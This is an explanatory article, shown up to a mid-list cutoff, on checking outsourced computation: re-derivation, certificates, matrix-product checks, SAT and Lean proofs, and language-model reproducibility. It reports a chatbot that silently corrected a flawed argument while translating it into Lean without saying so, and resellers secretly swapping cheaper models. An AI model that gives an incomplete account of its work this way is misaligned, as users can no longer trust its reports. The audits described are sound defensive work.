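# Checking outsourced computation by re-deriving the result, and where this fails

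## What does it mean to check a result by re-deriving it?

Verifiable computing is the study of how one party can check a computation that another party performed. The most direct check is re-derivation, which means obtaining the result again by a separate run, calculation or measurement and comparing it with the claim. Re-derivation is often impractical or impossible because the computation may take too long, its inputs may be secret, or a second correct run may give a different answer from the first. Other checks may still be possible in these cases. Some require far less work than the computation, and some can be used on results that no second run could reproduce.

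The survey *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, by Walfish and Blumberg, gives the example of a graduate student with genome data to analyse, who can rent a hundred computers for twelve hours for less than $200. If the student gets back only an output file, it could be wrong for several reasons. The owner of the machines may have misconfigured them, a disk may have corrupted the data, or the owner may have skipped the work and made up a plausible result. The student could rent another hundred computers, run the analysis again and compare the two files. Whether a match would show that the result is correct depends on what could have gone wrong and whether it could have happened in both runs.

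The subject took shape with *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, by Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991). They began with mathematical proofs too long for any one person to check, such as that of the Four Color Theorem, which rested in part on a long computer run. Their hardest example was a large tape said to hold the correct output of a huge computation. They wrote that one could repeat the computation, but that this would not catch a systematic error in the implementation. They showed instead how to make the computation produce a record that a small, reliable device can check at random points, in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length.

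Volunteer computing made this an everyday problem. The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS) has used volunteers' computers to look for very large primes since 1996, and SETI@home, which searched radio recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, had about a million active participants at its peak. *SETI@home* (2025), the project's own technical account, reports that some participants hacked the software to collect credit for jobs they had never run. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper, cites both projects as motivation. Cloud computing then extended the problem to anyone who rents a machine.

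### Prover and verifier

The party that performs a computation and claims a result is the *prover*. The party that must decide whether to accept the claim is the *verifier*, and it usually has much less computing power. In the standard set-up the verifier sends a program p and an input x, and the prover returns an output y with the claim that y = p(x). The prover may be honest, mistaken or dishonest. Two properties describe how good a checking procedure is:

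- *Completeness*: if y = p(x) and the prover follows the procedure, the verifier accepts with probability at least c, where c is close to 1.
- *Soundness*: if y ≠ p(x), the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever the prover does, where s is well below c.

A verifier needs both completeness and soundness, because accepting every claim gives perfect completeness and rejecting every claim gives perfect soundness. The protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues has c = 1 and s = 1/2, but the verifier can reduce the chance of accepting a false claim by repeating the protocol with fresh random choices. After twenty repetitions, that chance is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

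By this standard, re-derivation is an excellent check wherever it is possible. If p always gives the same output on the same input, a verifier who runs it on a reliable machine has c = 1 and s = 0, whatever the prover is like.

Checking that y = p(x) tests whether p was run correctly, but not whether p was the right program to run. If the student's program contains a bug, a perfect check will confirm that the buggy program produced the buggy output. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) treats finding such bugs as a separate problem, program verification, which involves comparing the program with a higher-level description of what it should do.

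### Four grounds for belief

The verifier can accept a claim on four different grounds, often in combination.

Re-deriving a result is the plainest way to check it. In auditing, a common form of this, the verifier re-derives a small random sample of many results. Walfish and Blumberg point out that auditing relies on errors being fairly frequent. If one output in a thousand is wrong, re-deriving fifty outputs chosen at random finds an error only about 5% of the time.

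A *certificate* is extra information, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer quick to check. GIMPS switched from re-derivation to certificates in 2020. For almost 25 years before that, a second computer had repeated each primality test. Now the first computer also produces a proof file. According to GIMPS's *Mathematics and Research Strategy*, nobody can fake this file, and checking it is more than 100 times faster than a standard double-check.

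In an *interactive proof*, the verifier sends the prover random challenges. Walfish and Blumberg compare this to a lawyer questioning a witness, where each answer restricts later answers until a lying witness can no longer answer consistently.

The remaining reason to accept a result is trust in the process or machine that produced it. The client may rely on a provider's accreditation or reputation, or on a tamper-resistant chip that signs whatever it computes. The signature ties the result to a particular chip, but as Woodcock and colleagues observe, the client still cannot tell from the signature alone whether the result is right, and has to trust the hardware.

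### What re-derivation needs

Comparing two results assumes that there is one correct result both should match, which can fail to hold even for ordinary arithmetic. SETI@home sent each job to two computers, but different processors and numerical libraries can produce results that differ in the last digits, and these differences accumulate. The project therefore treated two results as the same if their frequencies were within 0.1 Hz of each other and their powers within 1%. *BOINC* (2019), which describes the software platform that SETI@home adopted, also suggests grouping computers by hardware and software so that all machines in a group compute identical results, and comparing results only within a group.

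The verifier also needs the inputs and the method. This requirement is not met in the large and growing market for access to AI language models, where the client pays for a named model and receives only text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider can run a smaller, cheaper model and bill for the larger one. A client who does not have the larger model cannot run it to check. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints (addresses to which a customer's program sends its requests) belonging to unofficial resellers. They found that 45.83% failed a fingerprinting test, which identifies a model by its characteristic responses. On a benchmark of medical questions, one model scored 83.82% when bought from its maker and about 37% when bought from the resellers. The team had no access to the resellers' machines, but they could buy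 the same product from the official source and compare behaviour. They treat a matching fingerprint as evidence that a reseller swapped the model, but not as proof.

Running every job twice halves a project's useful capacity. A GIMPS double-check takes exactly as long as the first test, and volunteers have typically run it about eight years later. SETI@home reduced the loss to a few percent by trusting computers that had returned several verified results in a row and re-checking their work only occasionally, at random.

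The last condition, and the easiest to overlook, is that the verifier's errors must be independent of the prover's. Suppose each run independently goes wrong with probability e, and two wrong runs give the same wrong answer with probability q. The chance that both are wrong and still agree is e²q. For the older of the two primality tests that GIMPS has used, GIMPS estimates e at around 1.5% when the run reported no serious error. The project compares the last 64 bits of a very long number, so q is about 2⁻⁶⁴ for unrelated errors. That makes e²q about 10⁻²³, so results that match under these conditions are almost certainly correct.

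A shared bug invalidates the calculation, because both runs then make the same mistake and agree every time. GIMPS guards against this by shifting the starting value by a random amount before each run. The shift does not affect the final answer, but it gives the multiplication code completely different data each time, so a bug is very unlikely to produce the same wrong ending twice. GIMPS also confirmed the record prime of October 2024 with several programs on several kinds of hardware.

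Using different programs helps less than one might hope. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They probably don't, according to a summary in the University of Washington course notes *Probably not*, because programmers working separately from one specification often made similar errors.

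Language models show the same weakness, and researchers have measured something close to q for them. On multiple-choice questions with three wrong options, two models that err at random would pick the same wrong option a third of the time when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rate of 0.97 for one pair of closely related models, and finds that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions. Agreement between similar models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two GIMPS runs.

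### Five kinds of task

Loss of independence can spoil any re-derivation without leaving a trace. Which of the other conditions gives way first depends on the task.

| Kind of task | Example | First condition to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Function with one answer | Decide whether 2^136,279,841 − 1 is prime | Resources: the second run costs as much as the first |
| Search with many valid answers | Find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once | A fixed correct result: two honest runs may find different routes |
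| Sample | Draw a language model's reply to a prompt | A fixed correct result: two honest draws differ, and neither is wrong by itself |
| Computation that consults an outside source | Assess fitness for work, using a physician's judgement | The method: the verifier has no program that computes the physician's answers |
| Measurement | Record the radio power reaching a telescope during a given 107 seconds | The inputs: the 107 seconds are over |

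The failure does little harm in the search task. Two different routes do not contradict each other, and the verifier can follow the submitted route to see whether it visits every point.

A sample is harder to check, because the correct output is a random draw from a specified probability distribution, and a single draw shows very little about that distribution. If an ordinary program made the draw, anyone with the program, its inputs and its *seed*, the number that fixes all its random choices, can rerun it and get the same sample. A quantum computer has no such seed. A client who buys text from a language model usually doesn't get the seed either, but a check can still be possible. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents an audit for models whose weights (the numbers that define them) are public. The auditor sends 200 requests, computes how surprising each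 reply would be if it came from the advertised model, and counts the outliers. In tests on 26 honest endpoints, the audit raised a false alarm at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider secretly answered 10% of requests with another model, the audit caught it with probability at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 test settings, but never caught it in one of the other three. A client can therefore test replies that nobody can re-derive, with decent completeness and a soundness that depends on which model the provider swaps in.

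*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) models an outside source consulted during a task as an *oracle*, a function that prover and verifier can query but not inspect. In one example, an AI system drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and the conclusion depends on a physician's reading of the medical records. Another example is a drug candidate whose claimed properties rest on a laboratory test. In all such tasks, a cheating prover can misreport one of the oracle's answers and carry out the rest of the computation correctly, and the conclusion may then be false. According to *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026), without further assumptions the verifier may have to check every one of the oracle's answers, which defeats the purpose of a check that is meant to take little work.

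SETI@home shows the difference between checking a computation and checking the measurement it uses. Once the telescope's signal was on disk, the result of the analysis depended only on the recorded data, so two volunteers could confirm each other's work. Their agreement didn't show whether the recording was accurate. To test the receiver, the project's scientists beamed a radio signal of known frequency and power at it and looked for that signal in the output. A reader who believes a particular recording because of that test is trusting the process that produced it.

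### Complexity classes and quantum computers

Computer scientists classify yes-or-no problems by the resources needed to solve or check them. They usually consider a computation feasible if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

- **P** contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time. Whether a network has a round trip of the kind in the table is such a problem, since the route itself is the certificate. Researchers believe, without proof, that some problems in NP are much harder to solve than to check.
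- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes the other three classes.
- **BQP** contains the problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with a probability of error of at most one third, which repetition can make as small as one likes. It includes P, but nobody knows whether it lies inside NP, so a quantum computer's "yes" may have no short certificate of the ordinary kind.

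A verifier allowed polynomial time can solve any problem in P without help, so that limit is too loose for these problems. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore ask for a verifier whose running time is nearly proportional to the length of the input, however much longer the computation takes.

A quantum computer works on *qubits*. The state of one qubit consists of two complex numbers, the amplitudes α and β of the values 0 and 1, with |α|² + |β|² = 1. The state of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so a full description of 50 qubits takes about 10¹⁵ numbers. A *quantum circuit* is a sequence of elementary operations, called gates, that change the amplitudes. Each gate typically acts on one or two qubits. *Measurement* of all the qubits at the end gives a single string, with probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, and destroys the other amplitudes.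 An ordinary computer can save every intermediate value, and many of the checks that need little computation work on an encoded form of that record. A quantum computer can't save such a record, because measuring the qubits partway through generally changes the rest of the computation.

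## When is an answer easier to check than to find?

In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole published the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number of 21 digits:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Finding the two factors took a long search, but anyone can check them by multiplying them with pencil and paper in a few minutes, with no further proof needed. The gap between the work of finding and the work of checking grows with the size of the number. An ordinary computer can multiply two 500-digit numbers in far less than a second, but no published method would let it recover two well-chosen primes of that size from their product in any practical time.

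Multiplying the claimed factors checks them equally well whether they came from a person, an ordinary computer, or a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm, which factors in polynomial time. Correct factors therefore don't show how the prover found them. A prover who multiplies two large primes already knows the factors of the product, so a company that wants to demonstrate a quantum computer by factoring has to let somebody else choose the number.

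### Checking a matrix product

Cheap checks also exist for problems that computers solve easily. An n × n matrix is a square table of numbers, and each of the n² entries in the product AB of two such matrices is a sum of n terms, so the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a faster way to test a claimed product C:

1. Choose a list r of n random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
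2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. Multiply C by r, and accept if Cr = A(Br).

If C = AB, the two results always agree. Suppose C is wrong, and let D = AB − C. Then D has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. The i-th entry of Dr is d·rⱼ plus a sum that depends only on the other bits of r. Whatever that sum is, at most one of rⱼ = 0 and rⱼ = 1 makes the total zero. A fair coin toss decided rⱼ, so a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2.

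For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product has rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but a prover claims it is C, which has 21 in place of 20. If r is (0, 0) or (1, 0), the verifier gets the same result from A and B as from C, and the false claim passes. If r is (0, 1), the verifier gets (10, 20) from A and B but (10, 21) from C, and r = (1, 1) also exposes the error. The claim therefore passes for two of the four possible vectors, or half the time.

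One round of the test takes three multiplications of a matrix by a list, or about 3n² steps, as *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) notes. For n = 10,000, multiplying the matrices by the ordinary method takes 10¹² steps. Twenty rounds of the test take 6 × 10⁹, about 170 times fewer, and accept a wrong product with a probability of at most one in a million. Faster multiplication methods reduce the difference, but the best known running time, which *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives as about n^2.37, still grows faster than n².

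The prover must commit to C before learning r. In the example, a prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column and still pass the check. Fixed checksums always have this weakness. In an older scheme by Huang and Abraham, the verifier compares fixed sums of the entries, and infinitely many patterns of error leave those sums unchanged.

Drawing r from a larger set makes the test stronger. If the verifier works modulo a prime p and draws each entry of r from 0 to p − 1, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p. With a prime near 2⁶¹, one round is enough.

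The proof above subtracts C from AB, so it does not cover some useful kinds of matrix product that do not allow subtraction. One of them, used for finding shortest routes, replaces addition with taking the minimum, and *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) reports that checking it seems to be much harder. The test also saves no work on a single product of a matrix and a list, since checking Ab = c takes as many steps as computing Ab. *Maverick* (2026), which is about outsourcing the running of language models, points out this limit. But when A stays the same from one product to the next, as a model's weights do, the verifier can multiply r by A once, keep both r and the result secret, and then check each later product in about 2n steps.

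### Program checkers

Freivalds' test belongs to a wider class, program checkers, which Blum and Kannan defined in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). A program checker for a problem receives a program P that supposedly solves the problem, and an input x. It may run P on x and on any other inputs. If P is correct on every input, the checker must accept with high probability. If P gives the wrong answer on x, the checker must report a bug with high probability. If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, either verdict is allowed. Not counting the time P takes, the checker must also be faster than any program that solves the problem, so it cannot just solve the problem again.

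Their best-known example concerns *graph isomorphism*, the question whether two networks G and H are the same apart from the labels on their points. If P answers "yes", the checker uses further calls to P to work out a matching between the points, one point at a time, and then confirms the matching directly. A "no" is harder to check because there is no matching to confirm. The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, scrambles the labels of the chosen network, and runs P to compare the result with G. A correct P returns "yes" whenever G was chosen and "no" whenever H was chosen. If G and H are the same, a scrambled G looks exactly like a scrambled H, so P's answer can't depend on which was chosen, and each toss exposes the error with probability 1/2.

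A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, compares this approach with proving a whole program correct, which is hard, and testing it on examples, which gives no mathematical guarantee about untested inputs. A checker gives a guarantee, but only for the output it checks. It also avoids the shared bugs that weaken re-derivation, because it doesn't repeat P's method.

### When two correct answers differ

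A number has only one factorisation into primes, so a verifier with enough computing power could factor it again and compare the results. When a problem has many valid answers, such as finding a round trip through a network, this comparison would reject an honest prover whose answer differs from the verifier's, so the verifier has to check the prover's answer directly.

Sometimes, though, a valid answer is not enough. *Fine Grained Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goemans, Goldwasser and Holden, 2020) describes an authority that picks the numbers that everyone's encryption will depend on. Any user can check that the numbers are of the right kind, but the authority may have chosen them along with a secret that lets it break the encryption, and they would still pass the check. Users would be safer if the rules allowed only one choice and the authority could prove that it had made that choice.

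Gat and Goldwasser introduced *pseudo-deterministic* algorithms, which make random choices but give the same answer on nearly every run. Re-derivation is useful again for these algorithms, because two honest runs will nearly always agree. Such algorithms exist for several problems but have been hard to find for others. For example, a computer can quickly find a thousand-digit prime by testing random numbers, but two runs will find different primes. Both runs could instead search upwards from 10⁹⁹⁹ for the first prime, but mathematicians don't know enough about the gaps between primes to prove that such a search is always quick.

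*Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden, 2017) extends the idea to a verifier who gets help from an untrusted prover. For each input x that has a solution, the protocol singles out one solution s(x). With probability at least 2/3, the verifier outputs s(x) if the prover is honest, and either s(x) or a rejection if the prover is dishonest. The paper gives such a protocol for graph isomorphism, where s(x) is the matching that comes first in dictionary order. The prover has to show that no earlier matching works, which it can do by showing that certain pairs of networks differ, using a test much like the coin-tossing one above.

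The same approach probably fails for the hardest problems in NP. Goldwasser, Grossman and Holden proved that if any of these problems had a protocol of this kind with a fixed number of messages, a large hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which most researchers think unlikely. For example, when a logical formula has many solutions, a verifier can easily confirm that a given solution works, but to confirm that it comes first, the verifier needs evidence that no earlier solution exists.

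### Showing that nothing exists

Some claims of this sort have short certificates. Suppose a factory wants to make x + y as large as possible, where x + 2y ≤ 6 and 2x + y ≤ 6. The plan x = 2, y = 2 gives 4. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 3y ≤ 12, so x + y ≤ 4, and no plan can do better. This problem is a linear programme. Every linear programme that has a best solution also has such a certificate, which is a set of multipliers for the limits that proves the bound. For d variables and limits, according to Goemans and colleagues, checking takes about d² steps, while the fastest known way of finding the solution takes about d^2.37.

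Other proofs that nothing exists are enormous. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Ronald Graham offered $100 for settling whether one can split the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a triple. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is impossible. One can split the numbers from 1 to 7,824 this way, and a computer can check a given split in a second, but no split works for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

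To prove this, they turned the question into a logical formula. Each number i gets a variable xᵢ, true if i goes into the first group and false if it goes into the second. Each triple adds two conditions (*clauses*): at least one of its three variables is true, and at least one is false. The team then used a *SAT solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying every clause, to show that no such values exist. They split the problem into a million cases and solved them on 800 processor cores in about two days.

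The solver also wrote out a proof, which is mostly a list of new clauses. The checker confirms that adding each clause could not make a solvable formula unsolvable. The last clause is empty, and nothing satisfies an empty clause, so the original formula had no solution either.

This proof filled almost 200 terabytes. The team published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how they split the cases, and anyone can use it to regenerate the full proof.

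| Task | Processor time |
|---|---|
| Original search | about 35,000 hours |
| Regenerating the proof from the certificate | about 13,000 hours |
| Checking the regenerated proof | about 16,000 hours |

A sceptic who starts from the certificate therefore saves only about a sixth of the original work. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a stricter check, which used a checker that had been formally proved correct. That check took 2,608 processor days, or about 62,600 hours, which was more than the search took.

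With a proof, the sceptic has to trust fewer things. A second run of the same solver could repeat the same bug, but if there is a proof to check, the solver's bugs don't matter as long as the checker works and the formula expresses the original question. Heule and colleagues' program for producing the formula is 19 lines of C, short enough for a person to check by eye.

Better methods may reduce the work for particular problems. But researchers believe, again without proof, that some unsolvable formulas have no short proof of any kind.

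### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can write whole theories in a form that a program can check. In Lean, currently the most prominent language for this, the author writes a statement and its proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows by the rules of logic. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where the function ζ equals zero, and has deep consequences for how the primes are spread out. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Alpöge published the proof as code, without a conventional paper. The proof is 17 million lines long, so nobody could have refereed it in the ordinary way.

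Computers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), all 175,187 files compiled without error. The exported proof, about 62 gigabytes, passed one independent checker in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads and another, con-leche, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. The export matters because Lean source files can run their own code while compiling, whereas an exported proof is plain data. Dozens of people produced the same export, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement in which the Lean and Mathlib communities declared the proof correct.

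An author can also cheat by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) traced everything the theorem depends on and found only the three axioms that Mathlib uses throughout.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, reports that a repository published in July contained a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The false proof passed both Lean's kernel and an out-of-date version of the main independent checker by exploiting unrelated bugs in the two programs. Two small error rates can be multiplied when faults are random, as in a primality test, but not when a proof is built to exploit the faults of both checkers.

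Lean's developers fixed the kernel and then added con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still cause an error, so the developers also made a version in a second programming language. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) says that Breitner, who wrote con-leche, had not seen an AI system try to exploit such bugs unless somebody explicitly asked it to.

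All of this shows that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. In words, the statement is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even integer, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The formal statement includes the condition s ≠ 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and ζ has no value at 1. Lean treats division by zero as zero, and with Mathlib's definition ζ(1) comes out at about −0.977, a number with no mathematical meaning. Without the condition, if that number had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal statement would have been false whatever the truth about the primes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, a clause-by-clause reading of the statement, recounts that the first version lacked the condition and that two mathematicians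 pointed out the danger. Specialists had settled such points before Alpöge's proof appeared, since the definition was already part of Mathlib. Two separate tools then confirmed that the theorem in the 17 million lines was exactly this statement.

Other statements have had less scrutiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because its proof will pass every checker.

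In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. The Xena blog reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and that OpenAI never said it did. The statement of another recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

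A valid formal proof of a theorem also doesn't show that a written proof of it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a flawed argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a translation into Lean, the chatbot produced a correct proof, with no note that it had fixed the error. They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. At one point OpenAI's paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, where the matching Lean theorem needs five. The Lean code still proves the breakdown, but readers who want to rely on the paper's intermediate steps have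 to check them themselves.

### Answers without a known short certificate

For some questions, such as how many solutions a problem has, nobody knows what a short certificate could look like. A single division of the numbers from 1 to 7,824 into two sets, neither containing a Pythagorean triple, proves that such a division exists, but it doesn't prove how many there are. Heule and colleagues found a solution that leaves 1,567 of the numbers free to go in either set, so there are at least 2¹⁵⁶⁷ solutions, too many to list. Even a complete list would need a proof that nothing was missing from it.

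A win in a game can also be hard to check. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells on a board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. A written strategy can prove that the player to move can win, but it needs a reply to everything the opponent might do. With 40 cells empty, the opponent has up to 39 choices, then 37, then 35, which makes about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences if the board fills up. Many of these lead to the same positions, but the number of positions also grows exponentially with the size of the board. Beating the verifier in one game proves little, since the verifier may have missed the best defence. If every won position in Hex had a short certificate, NP would equal PSPACE, which few researchers believe. However, a powerful prover can still convince a weak verifier of a win, or of a count, by answering random challenges.

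## What does running the same program again show?

Few programs produce a certificate with their output, so a verifier who doubts a result often has to run the program again. Two honest runs of a primality test give the same result, but other programs, such as weather simulations and language models, may give different outputs from the same input even when nothing has gone wrong. Before comparing two outputs, the verifier needs to know how much honest runs can differ.

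### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most fractions as *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of digits and an exponent that gives the position of the point. After each addition the computer rounds the result to fit, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the usual 64-bit format:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

The cause is easier to see if each result keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

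Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many small processors that each add up part of a long sum. If each one adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition can change from run to run. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the order, but a different type of GPU may still divide the sum differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on two types of GPU can have similar overall accuracy but make very different predictions, even with settings that make each GPU repeat its own results exactly.

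*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists other differences between machines. A chip can compute a × b + c with one rounding or with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Random choices differ between runs unless the seed is fixed, and even with the same seed, an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each produce a different sequence. Donaghy and colleagues therefore call a computation *deterministic* if it repeats exactly on one machine, and *reproducible* if it gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. If the verifier and the prover use different kinds of hardware, the verifier can demand an exact match only if the computation is reproducible.

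### Duplicate runs and rebuilt programs

SETI@home's tolerances and BOINC's groups of similar machines were early ways of handling these differences. BOINC also lets each project decide how many matching results it needs. If the first results don't match, the server sends the job to more volunteers until enough results match or the job reaches a limit.

Duplicate runs are less reliable when providers work for money. Two paid providers can agree to return the same made-up result. *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (Eisele, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2020) reviews a proposal to break up such deals by rewarding the first provider who betrays the other. The proposal assumes that the providers need a contract to trust each other, but they don't if one person owns both. Clients can also cheat by posting a job whose output varies from run to run and then disputing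 a correct result. Eisele and colleagues limit their market to deterministic jobs, packaged with the software they need, and pay a mediator to rerun a job when client and provider disagree.

Software developers use re-derivation to protect people who download programs. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the file that users run. A user can read the source code, but can't easily tell whether the file came from it or whether somebody added a back door. With *reproducible builds*, the developers remove everything that would make two compilations differ, such as the current date, the name of the folder and the order in which the disk lists the files. They also publish the exact versions of the compiler and the other tools. Anyone can then compile the source code and compare the *hash* of the result with the hash of the downloaded file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed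 from a file's contents, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. Debian, the Tor Browser and Bitcoin Core use this method.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. Many people download models that someone else has *quantized*, meaning the weights are stored with fewer bits to save space. Anyone with the original weights could repeat the quantization, but the popular program llama.cpp by default does not guarantee the same file on different machines. Changing one compiler setting made the results identical on all the tested platforms with a negligible loss of quality, but the new setting was still not the default in September 2026. The publisher also has to sign a hash of an extra data file that guides the quantization, because an independent party could not recompute that file exactly on the processors tested.

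### Why a language model's replies vary

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model scores every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should give the same reply every time.

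Running a language model again on the same prompt usually doesn't reproduce the same reply. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The two continuations must have had nearly equal scores, and a tiny rounding difference decided between them, after which the model was continuing two different texts.

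The same request can get different replies because a server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides its sums. The reply therefore depends on how busy the server was, which the customer can't see and a verifier can't recreate. Many people had blamed the timing of parallel processors, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this explanation was mostly wrong, since the operations that produce a reply normally add their numbers in a fixed order regardless of timing.

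The company fixed this by rewriting the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, so that they divide sums the same way whatever the batch size. Ordinary software might split a sum over 1,000 entries into four pieces of 250 in one run and a different number of pieces in the next. The new kernels always split it into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these *batch-invariant* kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

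Batch-invariant kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, built on these kernels. The kernels make replies repeatable on one kind of machine, but a different GPU or software version can still change the replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or their version can also change a model's accuracy on a benchmark. Models that reason at length before answering are affected most, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

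Two runs with the same seed and sampling method use the same random numbers, so a reply sampled at a higher temperature is about as repeatable as one at temperature zero.

### Comparing a reply with a recomputation

A verifier who has the model's weights can feed the prompt and the claimed reply into the model together and compute its internal values at every position in one pass. This is much faster than generating the reply again, because the GPU can process all the tokens in parallel. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, reports that checking their work this way was up to 100 times faster than generating it.

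The method behind that figure is TOPLOC, which Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, designed to tolerate rounding differences:

1. After every 32 tokens, the provider looks at the numbers in the model's last layer (4,096 of them in the smallest model tested) and selects the 128 largest. Rounding errors affect large numbers least.
2. The provider records these numbers and their positions as the coefficients of a polynomial that gives the right value at each position. This takes 258 bytes, which the provider sends along with the reply.
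3. The verifier runs the prompt and the reply through its own copy of the model, finds the 128 largest numbers and compares them with the provider's.
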